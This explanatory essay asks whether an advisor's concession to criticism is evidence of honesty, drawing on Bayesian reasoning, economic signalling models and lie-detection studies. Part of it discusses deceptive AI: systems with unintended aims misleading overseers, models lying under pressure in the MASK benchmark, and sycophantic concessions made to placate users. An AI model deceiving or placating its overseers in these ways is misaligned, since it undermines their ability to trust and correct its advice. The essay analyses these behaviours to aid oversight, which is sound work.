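# Willingness to concede under criticism as evidence of an advisor's honesty

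## What could a concession tell an overseer about honesty?

People often depend on advice they cannot check. A town council, for example, cannot redo an engineer's soil survey. AI systems widen the problem because they give advice on subjects where few of their users could spot a false claim. One proposal is to criticise the advice and see how the advisor responds. On this view, an advisor that concedes to a good objection is more likely to be honest than one that defends its recommendation against every objection. The idea draws on the theory of evidence, economic models of expert advice, and research into lying by people and by language models.

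Suppose a council has to protect its town from floods. Its advisor, either a consulting engineer or an AI system, recommends a wall along the east bank of the river. The council is the overseer because it must decide whether to rely on the recommendation. A councillor objects that the soil there is too soft to carry a wall. The advisor has the soil surveys and can read them, but the council can't. The advisor then either concedes, by withdrawing or weakening the recommendation, or holds firm and leaves it unchanged.

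An honest advisor chose the east bank because it thinks a wall would work best there. A deceptive advisor says things it believes are false, or hides what it knows, to steer the council. It might be an engineer whose family owns the land, or an AI system whose training gave it an aim the council does not share. A concession might help the council tell the two kinds of advisor apart.

1. An honest advisor's recommendation depends on the evidence as the advisor understands it.
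2. A deceiver settles on its recommendation for some other reason and looks for supporting arguments afterwards.
3. A valid criticism, meaning one that gives a good reason to change the recommendation, alters what the evidence supports.
4. A valid criticism should therefore move the honest advisor and leave the deceiver where it was.
5. So a concession to a valid criticism is evidence of honesty, and a refusal to concede is evidence of deception.

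A concession can tell an overseer about an advisor's honesty only if the advisor can see that the objection is valid and the overseer can tell a valid objection from an invalid one. A council that asked for advice because it does not understand soil is badly placed to make that distinction.

### The conclusion written in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, gave a well-known illustration of the premise about fixed conclusions in *The Bottom Line* (2007). One of two sealed boxes, A and B, contains a diamond. Some signs, such as a blue stamp, are more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B outbids the other. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and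 leaves out those that favour A.

Yudkowsky argues that nothing written higher on the sheet can change the bottom line's value as evidence. The arguer would have written the same conclusion if the signs on the boxes had been different, so the conclusion is evidence of who bid more and may not be evidence of where the diamond is. He contrasts the arguer with a curious inquirer who lists the signs on both boxes before writing down an 85% probability for box B, and who would have written a different number if the signs had been different.

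An overseer can use criticism to test for this difference from outside. The council cannot rerun history with harder or softer soil, but it can give the advisor a new consideration and see whether the conclusion changes. In the first comment under the post, the economist Robin Hanson asked what would count as evidence that an author wrote the conclusion first. One reader proposed a record of accuracy, the lack of an incentive for bias, and spot checks for one-sided selection. Watching for concessions would be another answer, and a convenient one, since it requires neither a track record nor knowledge of the advisor's motives.

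The same reader raised a complication that counts against the argument. People with an agenda may hold their conclusions only tentatively, and so may still concede. Someone who starts from a preferred figure of 65, where an unbiased analysis would give 45, may lower it to 55 in response to the evidence and stop there. That concession is sincere, but the person is still biased, and falls somewhere between a deceiver and an honest inquirer.

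In a second post, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky gave a numerical example. A coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both cases are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and the odds become 8 to 1. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails, and the odds become 1 to 16. The same true report can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. Similarly, the weight of an advisor's "you are right, the soil is too soft" depends on how readily an honest advisor would say it and how readily a deceiver would.

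Courts deal with clever arguers by putting one on each side. Yudkowsky thought this almost as good as having a single curious inquirer when a question has only two sides. AI debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, relies on a similar hope. Yudkowsky also warned against using the point about clever arguers as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. If a clever arguer says the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime. Similarly, finding out that the council's advisor was a deceiver would not change how soft the soil on the east bank is.

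### Other reasons to concede or hold firm

An advisor is honest when its statements match its beliefs, and accurate when its beliefs match the facts. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used this distinction to test language models in *The MASK Benchmark*. They took a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. They then put the model in a situation that rewarded a false statement, and counted a lie whenever its statement contradicted its belief. Across 27 models, all from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Accuracy and honesty also differed within a single model of that period, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored about 86% for accuracy and 69% for honesty in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

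An advisor's accuracy affects how often they concede, independently of their honesty. An honest engineer who misread the survey and believes the ground is firm may well reject a valid objection. If the engineer read the survey correctly and made the right recommendation, they will seldom hear a valid objection. A council that judged honesty by counting concessions would underrate the engineer in both cases.

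Ren and colleagues deliberately left out of their test any prompt that claimed new evidence, since it might change what a model believes as well as what it states. Criticism is a prompt of this kind. When an advisor changes its recommendation after an objection, the overseer sees the new statement but can't directly see whether the advisor's belief changed too. The concession is honest if it did, but it is a false statement if the advisor still believes its original recommendation and gives way to end the argument. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, likewise classes deliberately vague answers meant to placate people as a breach of honesty, and asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic".

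That document also sets a broader standard than the benchmark does. Ren and colleagues counted only outright falsehoods, while Anthropic also counts selective emphasis and technically true statements as deception when they serve to create a false impression. By Anthropic's standard, the clever arguer with the diamond boxes could be deceptive without saying anything false. Deception by omission is also harder to catch through criticism, because the overseer has to think of the missing consideration before raising it.

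Apart from honesty, an advisor needs the competence to judge whether an objection is valid. It can hold a correct belief about the soil and still be unable to answer a confident councillor. An honest advisor that is unsure of itself may then abandon a sound plan.

Psychologists measure agreeableness, the inclination to go along with other people, separately from honesty. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* summarises earlier research in which people who changed their opinions tended to be more agreeable and more neurotic and to have lower self-esteem. Cheating is linked more closely to a different trait, Honesty-Humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalysed 16 studies with about 5,000 responses, most of them from tasks in which participants rolled a die or tossed a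 coin in private and could falsely claim a win for money. People higher in Honesty-Humility had much lower odds of cheating (an odds ratio of 0.53, where 1 would mean no link). Agreeableness, on one common measure, also went with less cheating, but it did not improve the prediction once the researchers took Honesty-Humility into account. Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2024), in *Filling in the missing pieces*, found the same using six measures of agreeableness with 1,916 people. So a council that knows only that its engineer is easy-going knows a little about the engineer's honesty, and rather more about how the engineer will respond to pressure of any kind.

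Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, describe how readily language models accept a user's counterarguments. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user beyond what the evidence supports. The essay *Honest Non-Signals* (2026) goes further and argues that backing down carries information in a human but none in an AI system. That would be correct if honest and deceptive systems backed down equally often in the same circumstances. If their rates differ, a concession is some evidence about a system's honesty, and the size of the difference determines how strong that evidence is.

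### How much a concession is worth

The likelihood ratio is the probability that an honest advisor would give a particular response, divided by the probability that a deceptive one would. The overseer multiplies its prior odds that the advisor is honest by this ratio to get its updated odds. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

The figures in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that honest advisors concede to 80% of valid criticisms and 20% of invalid ones. They sometimes fail to recognize a valid criticism, and sometimes give up a correct view in response to an invalid one. Deceivers concede to 30% of valid criticisms, perhaps when conceding does little to hinder their aims, and to 20% of invalid ones. The council initially considers an advisor equally likely to be honest or deceptive.

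If the councillor's objection is valid, and the council knows it, a concession has a ratio of 0.80 / 0.30, or about 2.67, which raises the probability that the advisor is honest from 50% to about 73%. Holding firm has a ratio of 0.20 / 0.70, or about 0.29, which lowers the probability to about 22%. A concession is therefore useful evidence but not proof. It is slightly stronger evidence than one head in Yudkowsky's coin example, which has a ratio of 2. The result also depends on the council's starting estimate. A council that already put honesty at 90% would move to 96% after a concession and to 72% after a refusal.

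If the objection is invalid, neither conceding nor holding firm changes the probability of honesty, assuming that honest and deceptive advisors concede equally often (0.20 / 0.20 = 1). That assumption may not hold. Deceivers who wanted to seem accommodating might concede to 40% of invalid criticisms. The ratio for a concession would then be 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, and conceding would lower the probability of honesty to 33%.

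Concessions can lose most of their value as evidence of honesty when honest advisors often fail to recognise valid objections. If honest advisors recognise so few that they concede to only 35% of them, the ratio drops from 2.67 to 1.17. An overseer will learn very little from this test on a subject at the edge of its advisor's abilities.

Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don’t*, developed a stricter version of the argument and then tested it on people. A hidden pot is either blue or red, and three out of every five balls in it match its colour. In each round an advisor draws balls from the pot, puts them back and tells a guesser which colour to choose. An unbiased advisor earns money when the guesser is right, while a biased one earns money whenever the guesser picks a particular colour. In the basic model, the biased advisor always names the colour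 it is paid for, and the unbiased advisor names whichever colour it has drawn more often so far.

Taken strictly, this makes one reversal conclusive evidence that the advisor is unbiased, because a biased advisor never reverses. But an unbiased advisor reverses only when its running count tips from one colour to the other, when its evidence is close to balanced. Its new recommendation therefore rests on very little, and a guesser with some draws of their own may do better to ignore it. A council could learn in this way that its engineer is honest and still not have a plan worth following.

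The experiment's 262 participants all came from the participant pool of Waseda University in Japan. As the model predicts, the more often an advisor reversed, the more guessers believed that the advisor was unbiased. But the human advisors' reversals were poor evidence for that belief. By the end of the tenth round, unbiased advisors had reversed 3.66 times on average and biased ones 2.88 times. The basic model predicts that biased advisors never reverse. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, though an experiment of this size could miss a modest one. Unbiased advisors reversed so often because they paid too much attention to the latest draw. In 89.5% of their decisions, they named the colour that was more common in that draw, regardless of earlier draws.

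These advisors were reacting to their own draws rather than to criticism, so the experiment only partly tests the argument about concessions. It does show how an honest advisor can make concessions less reliable as evidence of honesty. Someone who switches colour because of three stray balls is much like an engineer who drops a sound plan at the first mistaken objection, which looks the same from the outside as conceding to a good objection.

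The council knows little about soil, so suppose it cannot tell which of its criticisms are valid, and only one in ten is. An honest advisor then concedes to 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26% of all criticisms, and a deceiver to 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 20% = 21%. The ratio for a concession falls from 2.67 to about 1.24. If a share *v* of the criticisms is valid, the ratio is (0.2 + 0.6*v*) / (0.2 + 0.1*v*).

| What the overseer knows about the criticism | Ratio for a concession | Probability of honesty after a concession | Probability of honesty after holding firm |
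|---|---|---|---|
| It is valid | 2.67 | 73% | 22% |
| Half of such criticisms are valid | 2.00 | 67% | 40% |
| One in ten is valid | 1.24 | 55% | 48% |
| It is invalid | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |

The advisors behave the same way in every row. Only the criticism changes, and depending on its quality, a concession can be useful evidence of honesty or almost none. An overseer therefore has to consider the quality of the criticism behind each concession, because counting how often an advisor backs down is not enough.

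The council may still learn something from the advisor's reply. In the comments under his second post, Yudkowsky wrote that a listener's confidence in a clever arguer's box should rise with each point and then drop sharply when the arguer runs out of points. An advisor that holds all the soil surveys and wants the wall on the east bank has every reason to give the councillor its best answer. If that answer is weak, the objection was probably a good one, and the refusal to concede is stronger evidence against the advisor's honesty.

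## Who loses more by backing down, the deceiver or the honest advisor?

The council's test works only if deceivers concede to valid criticisms less often than honest advisors do. The usual explanation for such a gap is that deceivers have more to lose by backing down. Four good arguments support this claim, but none holds for every deceiver, and honest advisors also have something to lose.

### Why a deceiver may be unable to back down

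The simplest argument that the deceiver loses more is that backing down defeats the purpose of the lie. An engineer whose family owns the east bank makes money only if the council builds there, so withdrawing the recommendation means giving up a fortune. An honest engineer wants the town to stay dry, which a better site would also achieve, so conceding brings only some embarrassment.

This assumes that the deceiver needs this conclusion and no other. If the family owns land on both banks, the engineer can readily give up the east bank. If the objection concerns only the height of the wall, the engineer loses nothing by conceding and may make the rest of the plan easier to accept. An engineer who expects to advise the council for twenty years may give up one wall to keep its trust for a bigger contract later. An AI system with an aim its developers never intended may have no stake in most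 of the questions people ask it, and it can concede on those without setting back that aim.

Lies also support one another. Suppose the engineer has said that the soil is firm, and has backed this up by claiming that test borings struck gravel at three metres and that the survey showing soft clay covers a different field. If the engineer then concedes that the soil is soft, the gravel claim needs explaining and the survey may apply to this site after all. Honest claims support one another too, but an honest mistake usually has a cause that limits how many of them must be withdrawn. An engineer who misread one table can withdraw whatever came from that table and keep the estimate of the river's flow.

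This argument doesn't apply to an isolated lie. A deceiver who altered a single figure in an otherwise truthful report can withdraw it without undermining the rest. A deceiver who works by omission, like Yudkowsky's clever arguer, can back down even more easily, because there are no false statements to protect. If a councillor finds the survey the engineer left out, the engineer can claim to have overlooked it.

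An advisor who backs down may also have to explain the change. The honest engineer can give the real reason. The deceiver can't, and must pretend to have sincerely believed until now that the soil was firm. That story has to fit everything they said before, and every added detail is one more thing somebody can check. But a good criticism can supply much of the explanation. Once a councillor has pointed out the clay layer, "I hadn't considered the clay layer" is a respectable reason. So a deceiver can invent a reason most easily when the criticism is valid and specific, which is when the council would most like it to be hard. If nobody asks for a reason, the deceiver doesn't have to invent one.

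When an advisor admits a falsehood, the overseer has reason to look for others. A deceiver with other lies in the report has more to fear from that search than an honest advisor with a few other mistakes. But a deceiver can usually call the lie a mistake, and one mistake justifies a smaller search. Refusing to concede may even draw more scrutiny. If a council has the soil survey and its engineer denies what it shows, the council will probably recheck everything. And if the council has no way to check the other claims, the engineer has no search to fear, whether or not he or she concedes.

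A deceiver loses the most by backing down after telling many connected lies about a single decision to an overseer who can check them. One who left out a single fact, hopes for more work from the council, and hears an objection that supplies an excuse for the omission loses very little by backing down.

### Why an honest advisor may hold firm

An honest advisor who backs down may look incompetent. Economists have studied this risk for decades, mostly in models where advisors want to seem competent and nobody has a hidden stake in the decision. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who adjusts an investment as information comes in and wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager makes exaggerated adjustments, because bold moves suggest good information. Later the manager becomes too reluctant to change course, because by then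 a large change suggests earlier errors. Admitting that an earlier choice was bad always harms the manager's reputation in this model.

Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, found conditions under which a reversal improves an advisor's reputation instead. Put in the council's terms, the model runs like this:

1. The site is sound or unsound, with equal probability. The advisor is smart or mediocre and knows which, but the council doesn't.
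2. The advisor gets an early signal about the site and makes an early report.
3. The advisor gets a late signal, more accurate than the early one, and makes a late report.
4. The council makes its decision, and afterwards everyone learns whether the site was sound.
5. The council hires the advisor for another job, at a fee that depends on how likely it now thinks it is that the advisor is smart.

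The smart type's early signal is better than the mediocre type's, which is no better than a coin toss. The smart type's late signal is at least as good as the mediocre type's. Both types care about the fee, not about whether the wall stands up.

Suppose, using invented figures that fit Li's conditions, that 30% of advisors are smart. A smart advisor's early signals are right 70% of the time and late signals 95%, while a mediocre advisor's are right 50% and 70% of the time. Once the truth is known, the council can sort advisors by their record.

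| Record | Chance the advisor is smart, if everyone reports truthfully | Chance the advisor is smart, if mediocre advisors repeat themselves in 45% of conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 45% | 41% |
| Wrong early, right late | 26% | 39% |
| Right early, wrong late | 9% | 15% |
| Wrong both times | 4% | 2% |

In the truthful column, an advisor who corrects an early error ends up with a reputation of 26%, below the initial 30%, even though the correction was right. Reputation falls because the council has learned that the early report was wrong, and smart advisors make fewer early errors.

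When an advisor's two signals disagree, a smart advisor can be 89% sure that the late one is right, because it is so much more accurate than the early one. A mediocre advisor can be only 70% sure. Repeating the early report is a gamble for both, since it produces the best record if the late signal was wrong and the worst if it was right. The mediocre advisor has a 30% chance of winning that gamble and the smart one only 11%, so the mediocre advisor is more tempted to take it.

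Whether the mediocre advisor follows the late signal or repeats the earlier advice depends on the fee. If the fee rises in proportion to reputation, following the signal pays better, because it brings an expected reputation of 21%, against 16% for repeating, and everyone reports truthfully. Smart advisors then change their minds in 32% of cases and mediocre ones in 50%, so a change of mind lowers the council's estimate that the advisor is smart from 30% to 22%.

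Now suppose the council pays nothing to anyone it thinks less than 37.5% likely to be smart. If everyone reported truthfully, only an advisor who was right both times would reach that threshold, so a mediocre advisor with conflicting signals would do better to repeat the early report and hope it was right. As some mediocre advisors do this, those who change their minds are more likely to be smart, and the reward for a correct change rises. In equilibrium, mediocre advisors repeat the early report in about 45% of conflicts, while smart advisors follow the late signal. Mediocre advisors then change their minds in 27.5% of cases and smart ones in 32%, so a change of mind raises the council's estimate that an advisor is smart from 30% to 33%.

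In Li's model, a change of mind signals ability when mediocre advisors repeat themselves in more than (2*p*₀ − 1)(2*p*₁ − 1) of the cases where their early and late signals conflict. *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the accuracies of the smart type's early and late signals, and the threshold here is 36%. The condition holds when fees rise steeply for advisors with the best reputations. Li expects such fees where errors are catastrophic, as in wars, financial crises and preparation for natural disasters. In routine work, consistency tends to look better.

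The increase from 30% to 33% is small, and it occurs only if the smart type gains more confidence from the late signal than the mediocre type does. If the mediocre type gains more, and the smart type's early signal is accurate enough, both types stick to their early reports and the late report adds no information. If advisors don't know their own ability, consistency always signals ability. Mediocre advisors can be under severe pressure to stay consistent even when hardly anyone is smart. In one of Li's examples, only one advisor in a thousand is smart, and the mediocre advisors' late signal is right 90% of the time. Half of the mediocre advisors whose signals conflict still repeat their early report, which was no better than a coin toss.

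The council might avoid all this by not asking for an early report. An advisor who reports only at the end has no earlier position to defend, so both types give their late signal truthfully, but the council never hears the early signal. Asking for both reports at the end doesn't recover it when smart advisors improve faster, because advisors would give the late signal twice. A single final report is better when both types would otherwise stick to their early report, or when smart advisors are extremely rare. Two reports, taken as the evidence arrives, are better when both types would report truthfully. They can also be better when the council needs to be nearly certain, and would build after two favourable reports but not after one.

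In Li's model, the advisor receives new evidence privately rather than through criticism, and can ignore it without anyone noticing until the truth comes out. A councillor's objection is public, so ignoring a good one carries an immediate risk. That should make honest advisors more willing to concede than the model implies, provided the council can recognise a good objection.

### When people reward consistency

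Falk and Zimmermann (2017), in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, concluded from an experiment that consistency goes with skill and that other people value it. Their earlier working paper, *Preferences for Consistency* (2011), gives the details, which complicate that conclusion.

Participants looked at a text of 1,966 letters for a minute and estimated how many times the letter "e" appeared. They then did the same with a second text, knowing it contained the same number of "e"s. The correct answer was 233 both times, and they earned money for accuracy. In the main version, 32 other participants each chose between two of the 64 estimators for a further task, and earned more if the one they chose did well. These choosers saw only the gap between each estimator's two answers. An estimator who was chosen received 10 euros. A control version had 72 estimators and no choosers.

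Three quarters of the choosers picked the estimator whose two answers were closer together. Estimators whose answers differed by no more than five had about a 70% chance of being chosen, compared with about 22% for those whose answers differed by more than 31. The estimators anticipated this preference, and the average gap between their answers was 17 in the main version, compared with 54 in the control version.

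In the control version, a small gap was a reasonable sign of skill, with a correlation of 0.43 between the size of the gap and the size of the errors. In the main version, Falk and Zimmermann found no significant correlation. A weak one could have gone undetected among 64 people, but the obvious explanation is that poor estimators made themselves consistent by repeating their first number. The choosers relied on the gap, but their own choices had made it an unreliable sign of skill. An overseer who rewarded concessions could make them an unreliable sign of honesty in the same way.

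A second experiment showed honest stubbornness more directly. Participants guessed the number of peas in a bowl that held 3,000, and their payment again depended on accuracy. Of the 54 participants, 28 wrote down an estimate and watched the experimenter record it. Everyone then received a useful hint, the average guess of an earlier group (2,615), and gave a final answer. Those who had recorded an estimate gave final answers further from the hint than the others did, and earned less. They had no client to mislead and no reward for consistency. An engineer who has told a public meeting that the east bank is firm may stick to that claim for the same reason, even if it loses them money.

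### What the advisor backs down to

Some ways of backing down are safer for an advisor's reputation than others. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, studied an expert who recommends either a risky option or a safe one. If the client takes the risky option, everyone sees whether it worked, and the expert's reputation rises or falls. If the client takes the safe option, nobody learns whether the risky one would have worked, and the expert's reputation doesn't change. The expert recommends the risky option only if its chance of success exceeds *f* / (*s* + *f*), where *s* is the reputational gain from a visible success and *f* is the loss from a visible failure.

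Suppose a junior engineer would gain 1 if a wall she designed succeeded and lose 2 if it failed. She needs to be at least 67% confident in the wall to stand by it. A celebrated engineer has less to gain and more to lose, say 0.5 and 3, and needs to be 86% confident. Lukyanov and Vlasova derive this pattern on the condition that failures become sufficiently more damaging, relative to the benefit of success, as reputation rises. Their model has no critics, but one is easy to add. If an objection lowered both engineers' confidence from 90% to 80%, the celebrated engineer would withdraw and the junior would hold firm. A council that took the withdrawal as a sign of honesty would misjudge both engineers, because they agree about the soil and differ only in what success or failure would do to their careers.

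Retreating to "I don't know" is harder, since ignorance looks like incompetence. Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, asked how a client could get experts to say it anyway. In their model, some questions can't be answered by anyone. A good expert finds the answer if there is one, and otherwise knows that the question is unanswerable. A bad expert learns neither the answer nor whether one exists. In the initial version of the model, both care only about looking competent.

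Checking the answer afterwards doesn't stop experts from guessing. Suppose that 60% of experts are good, 40% of questions are answerable, and one of the two possible answers is right 60% of the time. If every expert were truthful, those who said "I don't know" would be either bad experts or good experts with unanswerable questions, and the client would put the chance that such an expert is good at 47%. An expert who guessed the likelier answer instead would have a 60% chance of being right, and the client would then be certain that the expert was good. A wrong guess would show only that the expert hadn't known, so the client's estimate would again be 47%. On average, guessing would raise the estimate to at least 79%, so everyone without an answer guesses.

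The result depends on how harshly the client judges a wrong guess. Backus and Little argue that the client can't reasonably treat a wrong guess as proof of a bad expert, because good and bad experts who don't know the answer have the same reasons to guess. If the client could commit to treating it as proof anyway, checking answers would sometimes be enough to deter guessing.

When the client checks whether a question was answerable, a good expert facing an impossible question can admit ignorance more safely than a bad expert can. The good expert knows the check will show that nobody could have answered, so saying "I don't know" keeps the expert's reputation at 60%, while a guess would destroy it. Bad experts don't know what the check will show, but they also admit ignorance if the client checks both the answer and the question, because doing so is worth 36% to them on average (60% if the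 question proves impossible, nothing if it doesn't) and guessing is worth 24%.

If 70% of questions were answerable, the bad expert's figures would be 18% for admitting ignorance and 42% for guessing. Bad experts would then often guess, though good ones would still admit when they didn't know. All experts will admit ignorance only if the share of answerable questions is no more than *g* / (*g* + *a*), where *g* is the share of good experts and *a* is the probability of the likelier answer. That limit is 50% in this example.

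Unlike checking only the answer, checking only the question gets good experts to admit ignorance. But by itself it gives experts who know the answer no reason to reveal it. Backus and Little show that caring even slightly about the quality of the client's decision can give these experts a reason.

The council may therefore do best to ask another engineer whether the available surveys could settle the question. If they couldn't, an advisor who retreats from "the soil is firm" to "I can't tell" has done nothing to be ashamed of. If a competent reader could have settled it in an afternoon, the retreat is evidence against the advisor's ability, but only weak evidence of whether they were lying before.

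How the overseer awards credit matters even when nobody checks anything afterwards. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who hears an expert and an uninformed "quack" at the same time and picks one. Each speaker wants only to be picked. The judge knows enough to rule out claims that are too far from the truth. If she rules out just one claim, she knows the other speaker is the expert. If she can't rule out either, she can't tell the speakers apart.

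Hörner and Onuchic model a person choosing between the claims of an expert and an uninformed advisor, and apply the model to people who compare two chatbots' answers when one system has the relevant information and the other is making something up. If the person breaks ties by tossing a coin, an advisor benefits from staying close to what she already finds plausible. If she favours the more extreme claim, that benefit disappears and the expert tells the truth. Neither chatbot in the model has an ulterior motive for deceiving the user, but the result still weakens the case for treating concessions as evidence of honesty. Giving way to a critic usually means moving towards what the critic already believed, and an advisor who knows nothing can do that as easily as an expert.

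### Who gives way in a long argument

So far the advisor has made only one or two statements. In a council meeting that goes on all evening, patience matters too. *A Conversational War of Attrition* (Meyer-ter-Vehn, Smith and Bognar, 2017) models two jurors who must agree on a verdict. Each has a private reading of the evidence, and they take turns voting until two votes in a row match. Each further vote takes up more of both jurors' time.

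One juror is a hawk, who minds wrongful acquittals more, and the other is a dove, who minds wrongful convictions more. With a bias of 0.2 on the paper's scale, the hawk prefers to convict if the probability of guilt is above 40%, and the dove prefers to acquit if that probability is below 60%. Strong enough evidence would change either juror's mind. Between 40% and 60%, they would disagree even if they had shared everything they knew.

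Each juror learns from the other's persistence, because only someone with fairly strong evidence keeps putting up with delay. When the jurors' biases are small and delay burdens them about equally, the one who concedes has come to agree with the verdict. When they are biased and delay burdens them little, the argument eventually becomes a contest of endurance, and the one who concedes still thinks the verdict is wrong. The two concessions look the same to an observer, but the longer the debate, the more likely it is that the juror was outlasted rather than persuaded.

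Bias and patience both make a juror hold out longer, at least when the jurors' interests are fairly close. In a disagreement between a hawk, who leans toward conviction, and a dove, who leans toward acquittal, a tougher hawk makes the dove concede sooner if they are only trying to outlast each other. If they are still trying to persuade each other, a tougher hawk makes the dove tougher too, because the dove can rely on the hawk to guard against freeing a guilty person and so pushes harder for acquittal. Surprisingly, some extra bias can then reduce both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals.

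Holding firm is no better a guide to what someone believes than conceding is. Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues show that a patient juror with little bias may play devil's advocate and keep arguing for a conviction after privately coming to favour acquittal. Agreeing would end the discussion, whereas another round of argument might show how strong the other side's evidence is.

The council and its advisor are unlikely to be equally patient. Councillors want to go home. An engineer with another client waiting may concede at nine o'clock to an objection they could have answered, while one who owns land on the east bank will gladly stay until midnight. An AI system can answer the fortieth objection about as easily as the first. Its overseer may well be the one who gives way, and the system's firmness mainly shows that arguing takes it little effort.

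### From competence and bias to honesty

Most of these models are about competence, and they show that changing one's mind can be evidence for or against an advisor's ability, depending on how fast the advisor's information improves, what the overseer pays for and what the overseer can check. The jury model is about bias, but only a mild kind. Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues exclude jurors who would want a conviction whatever the evidence showed, and the engineer whose family owns the land is biased in the same way.

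In the models, advisors with no hidden interest in the decision sometimes make dishonest statements. Li's mediocre advisor repeats an early report even though a better, later signal contradicts it, and so tells the council something the advisor thinks is probably false. That is a lie by the standard Ren and colleagues applied to language models. The advisor lies to protect their reputation, and would tell the same lie about any site. A council that caught the lie would be right to distrust the report, but wrong to conclude that the advisor had a hidden interest such as a land deal.

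Any conclusion about deceivers also depends on what the deceiver loses if the council rejects its recommendation, and what an honest advisor gains from a good decision. Suppose someone has just made a valid objection, and both kinds of engineer can see that it is valid. By backing down, the deceiver loses 40 in some common unit, counting the lost sale and the risk of exposing its other lies. The honest engineer gains 10, because it would hate to see the town build a wall that fails. Backing down also changes how able the engineer looks. The council doesn't know which kind of engineer it is watching, so we can assume this effect is the same for both.

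If backing down lowers an engineer's reputation by 5, the honest engineer concedes and the deceiver holds firm, so the council learns a great deal. If it lowers reputation by 20, neither concedes. If the council admires people who change their minds so much that backing down raises reputation by 50, both concede. In the last two cases, which economists call pooling, honest and dishonest advisors behave alike, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the council learns nothing. With these figures, the test separates the two engineers only when the effect of a concession on reputation is between a loss of 10 and a gain of 40.

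The council controls part of that effect. If it sneers at every correction, it will silence honest engineers along with the deceivers. It can also go too far the other way by promising its next contract to whichever engineer takes criticism most gracefully.

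## Do people who lie concede less than people who tell the truth?

Without prompting, liars correct themselves and admit gaps in their memory a little less often than truth tellers do. But when a questioner shows them evidence, liars often change their story to fit it. Most of this research is about people describing real or made-up experiences, so it bears only indirectly on how an engineer would answer the council's objections.

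### Corrections that nobody asked for

Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) is a method for judging whether someone experienced the event they describe. It grew out of practical work with child witnesses in Swedish and German trials for sexual offences, where the court often has only one person's word against another's. In 1989, Steller and Köhnken drew up a list of 19 criteria, and an assessor looks for each one in a transcript of the interview. German courts appoint psychologists who use the method, and judges usually rely on their opinion, according to *Proposing immersive virtual reality scenarios for validating verbal content analysis methods* (Iffland, Volz and Gubi-Kelm, 2024).

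Most of the criteria are supposed to be marks of real memory, such as quoted conversation or an unexpected complication. Others are things a liar would rather leave out, such as unprompted corrections, admissions of not remembering something, and doubts about one's own account. The theory is that liars want to look competent and sure of themselves, so they avoid whatever they think looks suspicious. Someone telling the truth worries less about this and may say, "It was Tuesday. No, Wednesday, because the shop was shut."

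Liars seem to be right about what looks suspicious. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people how liars and truth tellers differ. About 60% thought liars correct themselves more often, and only 15% gave the answer the research supports, that liars do so less often. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), which combined data from 153 samples, found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). An untrained council might therefore hold a correction against an honest engineer. An engineer who expects this has the same reason as a deceiver to keep the correction to themselves.

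The differences between liars and truth tellers are small. In 2003, DePaulo and colleagues reviewed 120 studies covering 158 possible cues to deception. Bogaard and colleagues note that nearly three quarters of the cues had no link to lying. The median difference between liars and truth tellers was 0.10 standard deviations, or a tenth of the usual spread between individuals. Only a few of the studies measured criteria like those in CBCA.

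A later, much larger meta-analysis, *Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) reality criteria in adults* (Amado, Arce and colleagues, 2016), combined 39 studies of adults. In the table below, the first two columns of figures come from its results, and the last two are calculated from them.

| What the speaker does | Studies | Average effect (standard deviations) | Probability of honesty after an above-average score, starting from 50% | Share of settings in which liars would do it more |
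|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects themselves unprompted | 29 | 0.16 | 53% | 37% |
| Admits a gap in memory | 34 | 0.25 | 55% | 20% |
| Doubts their own account | 26 | 0.20 | 54% | 30% |
| Criticises their own conduct | 13 | 0.04 | 51% | 46% |
| Total CBCA score | 31 | 0.55 | 61% | 19% |

The probabilities are rough estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for liars and truth tellers. "Above average" means above the midpoint between the two groups. An above-average number of unprompted corrections raises the probability of honesty from 50% to 53%, compared with 73% for one concession to a valid criticism in the council's invented example.

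The last column matters more for applying these results to a new setting. The effects vary widely between studies, by more than chance would explain. For unprompted corrections, Amado and colleagues estimate that the true effect would lie between −0.56 and 0.97 in 80% of settings, after allowing for scoring errors. If the effects follow a bell curve across settings, liars would correct themselves more often than truth tellers in more than a third of them. An overseer who doesn't know which kind of setting they are in has little reason to treat a correction as a sign of honesty.

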